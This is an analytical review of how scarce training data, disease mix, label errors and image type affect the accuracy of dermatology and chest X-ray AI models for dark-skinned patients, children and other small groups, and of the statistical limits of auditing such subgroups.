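That study excluded children, but other American figures can be used to estimate their share of dermatology visits. The survey behind *Patterns and determinants of pediatric dermatologic care in the United States* represents about 85 million children's visits for skin problems over seven years. If dermatologists handled 29.3% of them, they saw children about 3.6 million times a year. CDC's *Dermatology fact sheet from the National Ambulatory Medical Care Survey* (2020) estimates 37 million visits a year to office-based dermatologists,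 so children would account for roughly 10% of visits, compared with 3.0% of SkinMap.

Gröger and colleagues therefore seem to be right that a gap remains among patients who see a dermatologist, but it looks closer to twofold or threefold than the sevenfold or tenfold they report. The shortage could still be important, because a comparison with visits leaves out everyone who cannot get an appointment, including most of the children in a country with one dermatologist per million people.

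PASSION shows that even a few local dermatologists with phones can collect useful data. Countries with more specialists could collect far more. *Racial Differences in Work Relative Value Units for Outpatient Pediatric Dermatology Visits* (Cheema, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a billing study of visits by 10,063 patients. Publishing one photograph of each patient would have added six times as many patients to the public data as PASSION has.

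## How accurate are models on patients they rarely saw?

Models usually lose accuracy on dark skin, on unfamiliar diseases and on age groups missing from their training data. The loss varies widely and depends on more than the number of training images. The main studies of skin images report accuracy by skin type or by age but not by both together, so readers can only infer how well a model works for dark-skinned children.

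### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), the first public benchmark with biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. DDI contains 656 photographs taken at Stanford clinics between 2010 and 2020: 208 of skin types I or II, 241 of types III or IV, and 207 of types V or VI. For each growth on dark skin, the team looked for one with the same diagnosis on a light-skinned patient of the same sex and a similar age, photographed within the same three years.

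They tested three models that classify growths as benign or malignant. ModelDerm was available online. The team trained DeepDerm on a mixture of ordinary and dermoscopic images, and HAM 10000 on dermoscopic images alone. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign growth. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

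| | Original test | DDI, all images | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Types I–II, common diseases | Types V–VI, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Most of the drop in DeepDerm's score also occurred on light skin. The model scored 0.88 on its original test, 0.61 on light skin in DDI and 0.50 on dark skin in DDI. The new clinic, the new kind of photograph and the harder cases together lowered its score more than skin type did.

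To give a diagnosis, a model also needs a cut-off score above which it labels a growth malignant. With the cut-offs from their original tests, DeepDerm found 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 11 of the 48 on dark skin, and ModelDerm found 20 and 6. HAM 10000 labelled almost everything benign and found 4 of the 97. DeepDerm also mislabelled fewer benign growths as malignant on dark skin (32%, compared with 62% on light skin), so it was labelling all growths on dark skin benign more often. A lower cut-off would have caught more of the cancers on dark skin, but DeepDerm's AUC there was 0.50, no better than picking growths at random.

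The light and dark groups were matched, but they contained different mixes of diseases. When the team could not find the same diagnosis in a light-skinned patient, they accepted a similar one. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were uncommon types such as Kaposi sarcoma, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. Part of the apparent gap between skin types could therefore be due to how common the cancers were. Among common diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same for both groups, but the other two models still did worse on dark skin.

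If the cancers on dark skin had included the same mix of common and uncommon types as those on light skin, DeepDerm would have found about 29% of them instead of 23%, still far below its 69% on light skin. ModelDerm would have found about 22% instead of 12%, compared with 41% on light skin. These estimates are rough because they depend on only 16 common cancers on dark skin.

Daneshjou and colleagues then tried to close the gap without new images. They retrained DeepDerm using three methods that aim to make a model work equally well across groups. GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the largest error, while CORAL and CDANN push the embeddings of different groups closer together. None of them helped, and the AUC stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on light skin and between 0.45 and 0.50 on dark skin. However, the team had defined the groups by data source and diagnosis, so the training used no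 information about which images showed dark skin. Methods that use skin type directly might have done better.

The models improved when the team fine-tuned them, which means continuing their training on a small new dataset. The team used 60% of DDI for this, including about 125 images of dark skin, and repeated the process with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77.

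This is the study's best evidence that missing images caused the gap. But the models also learned about Stanford's photographs and uncommon diseases from the new images, which may be why the results for light skin improved as well. Fine-tuning on the light-skinned patients alone would have shown how much of the gain on dark skin came from images of dark skin.

Other studies have found a smaller difference on average. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin.

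### Is the problem dark skin or an unfamiliar disease?

A model that fails on a dark-skinned child with scabies may have been trained on too few images of dark skin, scabies or both. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately. They trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings from each of four models. One model had been trained on skin-cancer images, two on a broad range of skin images with text, and one (DINOv3) on ordinary photographs.

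The team measured the effect of skin tone with DDI and the effect of disease with SCIN, the collection of pictures from the public, in which rashes and infections are common. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each category, so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

The cancer model scored 0.62 on the kind of images it had trained on but only 0.21 on SCIN, where guessing among the seven categories would score about 0.14. On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin-type groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across models. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin group, and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone.

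The comparison probably overstates the effect of disease. The cancer images are dermoscopic close-ups and the SCIN images are ordinary photographs, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.21 includes the effect of the change in image type. The figures for skin tone are also hard to interpret. The classifiers had already trained on images of dark skin from DDI, so the figures measure the gap that remains after such training, not the effect of never seeing dark skin. Each skin-type group also had only 55 to 77 test images. If a model were 60% accurate on all three groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12 between the best and the worst.

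Another of the team's tests gives stronger evidence about disease. For each image, they checked how many of the ten most similar images had the same diagnosis, and subtracted the share expected by chance. The cancer model scored 42 percentage points on cancer images but only 6 on SCIN. DINOv3, which had no dermatology training, scored 16 on SCIN, and the better of the two broad skin models scored 23. Specialising in cancer seems to have made the cancer model worse at telling rashes apart, so it would be a poor starting point for diagnosing scabies on any skin colour.

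*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) also suggests that disease affects accuracy. The model it examined made more errors on certain groups of conditions and on images that showed a lot besides skin. After the researchers adjusted the model to the mix of conditions expected in a new setting, it matched dermatologists' accuracy on a dataset it had not seen.

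### What happens when training leaves out an age group?

Gottfrois and colleagues tested this on PASSION, their image collection from sub-Saharan Africa. Their model sorts images into four categories (eczema, fungal infections, scabies and other conditions), so random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.25. They trained it on one age group at a time and compared it with a model trained on the same number of images from all ages.

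| Patients in the training data | Balanced accuracy | All ages, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only over 16 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Only 16 and under | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The score fell 25 points when children were left out of training and 4 points when older patients were left out. These drops are not directly comparable, because the test set contains both age groups and most of its images probably show children. The model trained on older patients was therefore tested mostly on an age group missing from its training data, unlike the model trained on children.

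We can roughly allow for this by assuming that children make up three quarters of the test images and that each model did as well as the all-ages model on the age group it was trained on. The model trained on older patients would then have scored about 0.35 on children, and the model trained on children about 0.54 on older patients. These figures are approximate because balanced accuracy is not exactly a weighted average of the scores for each age group. Both models would have lost a lot of accuracy on the age group they had never seen, though the loss on children would still be larger.

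Age may not be the only reason for that loss. Leaving out the children also removed every patient from Malawi and Tanzania, and so most of the patients with "other" conditions, a category that accounts for a quarter of the balanced accuracy. A model trained on few examples of that category could score badly even if age made no difference. In a separate experiment, models averaged 0.61 when trained without one of the three collection regions, compared with 0.68 when trained on all three, and scored lowest without Malawi and Tanzania.

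The main model's scores did not rise with the number of images of each skin type. It scored 0.72 on type III, 0.66 on type IV, 0.70 on type V and 0.73 on type VI, although type VI had only 88 test images and type V had 341. Those 88 images are too few to show that type VI is really the easiest, but there is no sign that the model failed on it. Type VI is rare in PASSION, but most of the other patients also have brown or dark skin, so the model may have learned much of what it needed from them.

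#### Changing the mix of patients on purpose

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, controlled the mix of ages and sexes more precisely. After removing repeat images of the same patient, they had 35,884 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive. They used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under fixed conditions, to select training sets with exact shares of each age, sex and diagnosis. They tested every model on a balanced set of patients and repeated the process with five random selections.

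The standard model did clearly worse on women when 95% of the training images showed men, but it did about equally well on both sexes when 95% showed women.

For age, the team compared a balanced training set with one weighted towards younger patients and one weighted towards older patients. The models were most accurate on the youngest group in all three cases, even though the set weighted towards older patients had about 820 images from patients over 80 and only about 120 from those aged 50 or under. The team suggests that wrinkles and uneven pigment on older skin hide the signs of disease, but did not test this.

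Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, and their training set of older patients was half the size of the set of younger patients. The results do not include skin type, and they cannot show how the models performed on children because the youngest age band runs from 0 to 50.

### Results for vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from both images and text, and many can answer questions about a picture. In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their model with several others on 3,333 images from the ten most common disease categories in Fitzpatrick17k.

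| | Accuracy on type V | Accuracy on type VI |
|---|---|---|
| SkinGPT-R1 | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 30.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 26.0% |

MedGemma scored lowest on type VI, but SkinGPT-R1 scored lowest on type I, the lightest, at 41.4%. The team had designed SkinGPT-R1 to process images differently depending on the patient's estimated skin tone. They had also trained it on 8,220 images from the Fitzpatrick Black Skin Disease Dataset. If that dataset draws on Fitzpatrick17k, as its name suggests, the model may have trained on some of the dark-skin images in the test.

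On DDI, SkinGPT-R1 was right for only 7.1% of its worst skin-type group, or about 1 answer in 14. The team describes this as a five-fold improvement because another model, LLaVA-Med, scored 1.4% on skin types V and VI.

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists judged the answers of an older model, SkinGPT-4, on 300 SCIN cases. Its diagnostic accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between the lightest and darkest skin, and its usefulness to patients differed by 15. The cases covered six diseases and six skin types, about eight per combination, so these figures are approximate.

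GPT-4o mini is several generations old by late 2026, and its scores are a poor guide to how the newest models would do.

None of these skin studies reports accuracy for a combination of skin type and age. Gottfrois and colleagues could calculate it for PASSION without training a new model. If the dataset has about 1,700 images of dark-skinned children, as estimated earlier, its test set should include about 340 of those images.

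### Children in other medical images

Children are also scarce in public collections of X-rays and other scans. *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets* (Zamora Hua, Heller and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 datasets. A third of these did not record patients' ages, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. Where ages were available, 6,026 of 512,608 patients (1.2%) were children, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026).

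The team also tested models trained only on adults on images of children. These models flagged healthy infants as having enlarged hearts. A healthy infant's heart takes up a larger share of the chest than an adult's, so a model that has learned adult proportions will mistake it for an enlarged one. In an earlier poster on the project, *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, Hua, Heller and colleagues concluded that training on adult-only datasets "can consistently lead to age bias".

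This error is a false alarm, which could lead to unnecessary tests. The cancer models instead missed disease on dark skin. An auditor therefore needs to measure both kinds of error in each group, because overall accuracy would not show which one the model makes.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Chest X-ray datasets are large enough to compare many combinations of age, sex and race. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three American datasets, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a disease whom the model labelled "no finding".

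In MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the model missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates of missed disease were often higher still in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. They were higher in Hispanic women than in white women, and highest in people under 20 who were also female, Black or insured through Medicaid.

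However, the smallest groups did not consistently have the highest underdiagnosis rates. Women had a higher rate than men, although 48% of the images were of women. Only 3% of the images were of Asian patients, compared with 19% for Black patients and 6% for Hispanic patients, yet Asian patients were not among the groups with raised rates.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. The models were more likely to label these patients healthy, whereas an overall drop in accuracy should have raised both kinds of error.

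In a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, by contrast, the model missed disease most often in men and in people over 80. The institutes' hospital admits patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the test set had few people over 80, so this result may not apply elsewhere.

#### A foundation model with the same problem

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a newer kind of model called a foundation model. Foundation models learn from a large, general dataset and can then do many different tasks. CheXzero learned by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports, without a separate list of diagnoses.

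In MIMIC, underdiagnosis was about 20 percentage points more common among women aged 18 to 40 than among women over 80. The dataset has 25,350 images of the younger women and 29,209 of the older ones, so neither group is rare. Black women also had a particularly high rate of underdiagnosis.

The team also found the age gap in a Spanish dataset, where they compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80 on 48 findings. For 45 of these findings, the miss rates of the two groups differed by more than 20 percentage points.

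Yang and colleagues also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. Overall, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but it had larger gaps between groups. The comparison is weaker for combinations such as Black women. The full dataset's shares of women and Black patients suggest that only about 15 of the 666 images were of Black women. The team reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but these probably come from comparing repeated resamples of the same images, and resampling cannot make up for having so few patients.

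### Is scarcity the cause?

Scarcity appears to be one of several causes of lower accuracy. The strongest evidence is that about 125 images of dark skin, along with other images from the same clinics, were enough to close the gap in DDI. The sex experiment partly supports this, because the model did worse on women when they were scarce. But scarcity cannot explain why a model missed so much disease in a group with 25,350 images, or why skin-cancer models did best on the youngest patients even when that age group was the rarest.

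#### Different rates of disease

In chest X-rays, part of the explanation may be that some groups are ill less often. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. If half of older patients are sick, an older patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of being sick. If a tenth of younger patients are sick, a younger patient with the same shadow has a 31% chance. A model that flags anyone with more than a 50% chance of being sick would flag the older patient and classify the younger one as healthy.

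Adding more young patients would not fix this if the same share of them were sick. The model would also have to recognise age from the X-ray, which seems possible. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's embeddings, and it identified patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94. They also found that disease rates differed between groups, but they did not show that the model uses age in its diagnoses.

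Fairness is harder to define when disease rates differ between groups, because an imperfect model cannot make every type of error equally often in both. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that when their model labeled patients healthy, it was right more often for young patients than for older ones, because few young patients were sick. Yet it missed a larger share of sick young patients than of sick older patients. The team argues that the rate of missed disease should still be equal across groups, because a missed diagnosis harms a sick patient however rare the disease is in their group.

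#### Differences in appearance

A disease can also be harder to recognise in some patients, however many images a model is trained on. This may be why accuracy fell with age in the study by Raumanns and colleagues. Other appearances, such as scabies on a toddler's palms and scalp or an infant's large heart, are merely unfamiliar and may be easy to learn from enough examples. A missing group therefore matters more when it looks different from the groups that remain.

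The contrast between a growth and the surrounding skin could affect accuracy more than skin tone does. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) sorted DDI's images by this contrast and found that models trained on the ISIC 2019 dataset performed better on high-contrast images. Fine-tuning on more diverse images narrowed the gap. A pale growth can stand out more on dark skin than on pale skin, so skin type is only a rough guide to which images will be difficult.

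#### Errors in the labels

Many training labels come from doctors who saw only a photograph. In DDI, the majority vote of three dermatologists identified 41 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 19 of the 48 on dark skin. A model trained on such labels would learn to classify many cancers on dark skin as benign, and adding more images with the same errors would not help. But mislabelled cancers are unlikely to explain why the HAM 10000 model did worse on dark skin, even among common diseases, because all the cancers used to train it were biopsy-confirmed.

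Chest X-ray labels usually come from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that nobody has checked whether it works equally well for every group. If the software wrongly recorded a disease in a healthy young woman, a model that correctly called her healthy would appear to have missed it. Such errors cannot fully explain the gaps between groups, because the gaps also appeared in the CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled directly.

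#### Differences between the pictures

Poor photographs do not seem to explain the results in DDI. The three dermatologists rated the quality of every image, and their ratings did not differ significantly between light and dark skin. Rulers and pen marks can also mislead a model, and DeepDerm did worse on images that contained them. But they were less common in the images of dark skin, so they should have made the gap smaller.

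Image type may matter more when the groups come from different sources. If most images of children are phone photographs and most images of adults are dermoscopic, a model that fails on phone photographs could appear to fail on children.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out why a model fails on dark-skinned children, researchers would need images of light-skinned and dark-skinned children and adults with the same diseases. They could then change one thing at a time in the training data while keeping its size the same, and test every model on the same patients.

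| What the researchers change | Result that would support this cause |
|---|---|
| The number of images of dark-skinned children | Scarcity: the gap closes as the number rises |
| Nothing further, once all four groups have equal numbers, labels, pictures and disease rates | Appearance: a gap remains |
| The labels, replacing judgements from photographs with biopsies or examinations in person | Label errors: the gap shrinks |
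| The pictures, using the same phones and lighting for everyone | Picture type: the gap shrinks |
| The share of each group with each disease | Disease rates: the gap changes even though the group's size does not |

The researchers should also make each of the other three groups scarce in the training data in turn. If the model becomes less accurate for dark-skinned children when they are scarce, but not for light-skinned adults when they are scarce, scarcity alone cannot be the reason. Raumanns and colleagues found this kind of difference between women and men. Their selection method can control several attributes at once.

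Parts of this design already exist. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* set out to compare models trained on equal numbers of images of lighter and darker skin, which would rule out scarcity as an explanation for any difference in performance. It did not include age. Kunwor and colleagues note that they could not measure how skin tone and disease interact, because DDI and SCIN use different sets of diagnoses. They call for a collection that records both skin tone and condition under a single set of labels.

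The main obstacle is that PASSION includes few dark-skinned children with scabies, and researchers would have to split them between training and testing. It also has no light-skinned patients for comparison, so researchers would need to find light-skinned children with the same diseases elsewhere and photograph them in the same way.

Researchers could run a partial test now with chest X-rays. They could train one model on all available images of women aged 18 to 40, another on a tenth of them and a third on a hundredth, keeping the share of sick patients the same. If underdiagnosis barely changed, more images would be unlikely to solve the problem for this group. Researchers could then keep the number of images fixed and raise the share of sick patients, to see whether the model missed fewer of them. The results might not carry over to skin disease, where a rash can look very different from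 one patient to the next.

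## Why is it hard to test a model on a small patient group?

When a model is tested on only a few patients, the results depend heavily on chance. A model that often fails on dark-skinned children could do well on the handful in the test set, and a model that works equally well for everyone could look biased. Larger groups reduce both risks. How often a model misses a disease can only be measured in patients who have it, and a small group may include very few of them.

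### How uncertain is a result from 20 patients?

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a model correctly identifies. If a model finds 18 of 20 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. The model could plausibly miss three cancers in ten or three in a hundred. If it found 180 of 200, the interval would run from 85% to 93%. Ten times as many patients make the interval only about a third as wide, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of patients.

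These intervals use Wilson's method. The simpler textbook formula takes the measured value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 18 out of 20, that gives 77% to 103%, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use Wilson's method for accuracy and sensitivity in *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing medical imaging models across patient groups. The usual interval for AUC also fails in small groups, so they replace it when a group has 50 patients or fewer, or when the model's AUC is 1.

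A model that makes no errors on a small group of patients may still have a high error rate. For example, a model that is wrong for 9.5% of patients has a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of 30. When a test finds no errors, a common shortcut called the rule of three estimates the highest plausible error rate as three divided by the number of patients, which is about 10% for 30 patients. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 patients with no errors.

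By the rough estimate given earlier, PASSION includes about 140 dark-skinned children with scabies. If a fifth of them are in the test set, that is 28 children. A model that recognised 25 of the 28 would have a sensitivity of 89%, with an interval from 73% to 96%. Counting each child's photographs separately would make the interval too narrow.

### How large a failure can a test detect?

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a true gap of a given size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test would usually find, where "usually" conventionally means 80% of the time. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ patients and a typical sensitivity of p, it is roughly:

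minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of tests to find a significant gap.

The next table applies the formula to a model with a sensitivity of about 85%. Only patients with the disease count.

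| Sick patients in the small group | Detectable gap, comparison group of the same size | Detectable gap, very large comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1 point |

Adding more light-skinned adults to the test set reduces the smallest detectable gap, but with 30 sick children in the small group, no number of adults will bring it below 18 points. Halving that limit takes four times as many sick children. If one child in 20 has the disease, a test with 400 sick children needs 8,000 children in total.

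Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing method on simulated patients with 16 diseases. They measured the gap between groups as the difference in sensitivity or in false alarms, whichever was larger. Their formula is the one above with equal groups and p = 0.30. It implies that detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 1,320 sick patients per group. Each disease affected 17% to 38% of the simulated patients, so a group would need roughly 3,500 to 7,800 patients in all.

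The paper itself gives about 8,000 patients, based on a separate simulation. But its table puts the power at 73% for 8,000 patients and 88% for 12,000, so reaching 80% would take closer to 10,000. The same table lists a minimum detectable gap of 0.016 for 8,000 patients, which cannot be right if the test misses a gap three times as large 27% of the time. The exact number needed is therefore unclear, but it is in the thousands.

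None of the 78 groups in the simulation was nearly large enough. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, 54 groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. When Roy and colleagues crossed race with insurance, the smallest group had an average of three sick patients, for which their formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 1.02. A gap cannot exceed 1, so the test could not reliably detect a gap even if the model found every case in one group and none in the other. Crossing race with insurance also produced the largest measured gap in the study, 0.70 on average. Roy and colleagues did not test whether this gap was significant because they had not set a minimum group size in advance.

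Among single attributes, the gap for race (0.27) was larger than the gap for food security (0.19), but the race gap was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, while the food-security gap was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine sick patients, and the smallest food-security group had 123. The gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not significant for any disease, but the minimum detectable gap was 0.33, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model treated age groups equally.

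The formula is only a guide. The gap for disability was 0.10, below the formula's minimum of 0.17, yet it was significant in all 16 diseases. This is probably because the significance tests pooled three simulated populations, while the formula used the number of patients in one.

Power falls just as quickly in real hospital data. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using 50,650 test admissions. Power was adequate for 75.0% of the groups defined by one attribute, 31.3% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

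Power in that study means the chance of detecting a difference in AUC between the two models within one group. Detecting a difference between two groups of patients would often be harder, because much of the random variation from sampling patients cancels out when two models are compared on the same patients, but not when two separate groups are compared.

Even a group with thousands of patients can be too small to test a model on. In Adu Bonsu's data, 3,386 patients with heart diagnoses gave adequate statistical power, but 4,106 patients under 40 with no recorded chronic illness did not. This is probably because few of the younger patients died, which makes it hard to measure how well a model predicts deaths. Similarly, a test set could include thousands of dark-skinned children but too few with a rare disease to measure how often a model misses it.

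### How chance creates gaps between groups

Small groups can also make a fair model look biased. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for every group, and an auditor tests it on 20 groups of 30 patients. The best and worst results will differ by about 24 percentage points on average, roughly the gap between 29 out of 30 correct in one group and 22 out of 30 in another. The average gap would be about 7 points with only two groups of 30, and about 8 points with 20 groups of 300.

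In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of overall disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them and the average distance from the mean. All six overstated the true disparity in simulations, and the error grew as the researchers divided the same 5,000 people into more groups.

An auditor who compares attributes could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Crossing six skin types with five age bands gives 30 groups, which will tend to show a larger gap than the six skin types alone, even if the combination of skin type and age has no effect on the model's performance.

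Lum and colleagues' correction uses the variance, a measure of how widely the groups' results are spread. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the part that comes from chance, and the chance part can be estimated and subtracted:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of [accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / group size]

In the example with 20 groups, chance adds 0.85 × 0.15 / 30 = 0.00425 to the variance. The true variance is zero, so the measured variance will be about that size, and the correction removes nearly all of it. If the corrected variance is negative, the team sets it to zero.

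Finding a confidence interval for the corrected variance takes a second correction. Auditors often use bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. Chance then enters twice, first when the original patients are selected and again in each redraw. The team therefore subtracts almost twice as much from each redrawn result:

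chance part in a redraw = average of [2a(1 − a)/n − a(1 − a)/n²]

Here a is a group's accuracy in the redraw and n is its size. In simulations with 100 groups of 50 people, the second correction made the 95% intervals much more likely to include the true variance. When all the groups had the same true accuracy, intervals with one correction never included the true variance in 1,000 attempts, while intervals with both corrections included it 99.7% of the time. When true accuracy varied between groups, the intervals included the true variance 67.6% of the time with one correction and 94.9% with both.

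Lum and colleagues also tried the method on census records, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the corrections, the model's sensitivity appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups, but with them the intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

The correction works less well for the smallest groups. If a model is right for all five patients in a group, the formula estimates that chance adds no variation, even though chance can strongly affect results in a group that small. The corrected variance also summarizes all the groups together, so one failing group can have little effect on it. If one of the 20 groups had a true accuracy of 70% and the rest had 85%, the failure would add about 0.0011 to the variance. Random variation in the measured variance is typically about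 0.0014, so an auditor could easily miss the failure.

### Testing many groups and searching for new ones

Testing each group separately can show an auditor which one is failing, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 independent tests on a fair model have a 64% chance of flagging at least one group. Testing a fair model on all 684 combinations of skin type and condition in Fitzpatrick17k would wrongly flag about 34 of them.

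The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 groups, each is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real failures harder to find. For a group with 30 sick patients and a very large comparison group, the minimum detectable difference rises from 18 to 25 points. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a less strict rule, which limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds as samples become large, so it is weakest for small groups.

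Even a single standard test can go wrong in a small group. In Adu Bonsu's simulations, the test reported a difference between two equally good models in 60.6% of groups of 25 patients, while its formula had predicted 29.2%. The two figures were closer in groups of about 200 or more.

Looking at the results first and then testing whichever group did worst can also produce a false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen avoid this by testing every group above a minimum size and correcting for the number of tests. They compare each group with people who differ from it on every attribute, which takes far fewer tests than comparing all possible pairs. For example, dark-skinned children would be compared with light-skinned adults, which could reveal a gap but not whether it came from age, skin type or the combination.

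Whether a test finds a difference between groups also depends on the measure used. In a test on skin-lesion images, Sutariya and Petersen found significant differences between groups in accuracy but not in AUC. The differences in accuracy seemed to come mainly from how common cancer was in each group. For example, a model that misses half of all cancers and makes no other errors is 99% accurate in a group where 2% of lesions are cancers, but 90% accurate where 20% are.

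They confirmed that a chest X-ray model wrongly called sick patients healthy more often in some racial groups, again without a significant difference in AUC. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the same cut-off score missed more sick patients in some groups than in others. An auditor who checked only AUC would not have found this difference.

#### Searching for groups that nobody has named

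Some auditors use software to search for groups in which a model does badly. This can reveal failures that auditors would miss if they compared only groups defined by recorded attributes, but searching many groups will also turn up some where the model did badly by chance. In the earlier example of 20 groups with a true accuracy of 85%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 72% on average. If the auditor then tested the model on new patients from that group, its accuracy would be about 85% on average.

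Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, guarded against this by finding groups in one set of images and measuring a model's performance on another. They studied a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays. Their software sorted the images into 15 groups, based on embeddings from a general-purpose image model and the tested model's own predictions. It then assigned 22,281 separate test images to those groups.

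Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups, a wider range than across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and race. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 groups differed significantly from the rest in accuracy, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. However, some of the differences arise because the groups were formed using the model's predictions. The group with the lowest accuracy consisted mainly of images that the model had labelled as showing an enlarged heart, so the model correctly flagged 98% of the enlarged hearts in that group but also wrongly flagged 98% of the normal ones. This was also the only group with a significant difference in AUC, which suggests that the model had some trouble distinguishing enlarged hearts from normal ones in these images as well.

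Some groups had a recognisable theme, such as side-view X-rays or patients with pacemakers, but nothing in the recorded data explained others. Switching to an image model trained on medical pictures produced different groups, more of them linked to lung disease, so the groups depend partly on which image model is used. Bissoto and colleagues suggest having specialists examine the unexplained groups and, in the meantime, checking the tested model's answers for those patients.

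They also retrained the model to do better on the group with many pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but they had only 200 such images to test it on. A gain of 3 points is about one standard error in a sample of that size, so it could be luck.

This approach would be hard to use for dark-skinned children with scabies. The auditor would need enough of them in one set of images to find the group, and enough others in a second set to test it. Splitting 28 children in half would leave 14 for each step.

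### What "no significant difference" means for a small group

The smaller a patient group is, the worse a model's results for that group must be before a test can prove harm. Ferrara and colleagues calculated the minimum group size at which proof is possible. Suppose a model refers 10% of all patients to a specialist. If it referred nobody in a group of 30, the result would still not be statistically significant. The group would need at least 35 members, with none referred, because that would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. If the model referred half of all patients, a group of ten with nine not referred would be enough.

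The usual rule of acting only on statistically significant gaps therefore protects small groups less. In the earlier example with a very large comparison group, a test would detect a 5-point gap 80% of the time in a group with 400 sick patients, but only about 12% of the time in a group with 30. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that some existing measures "lower the fairness bar" for smaller groups in this way.

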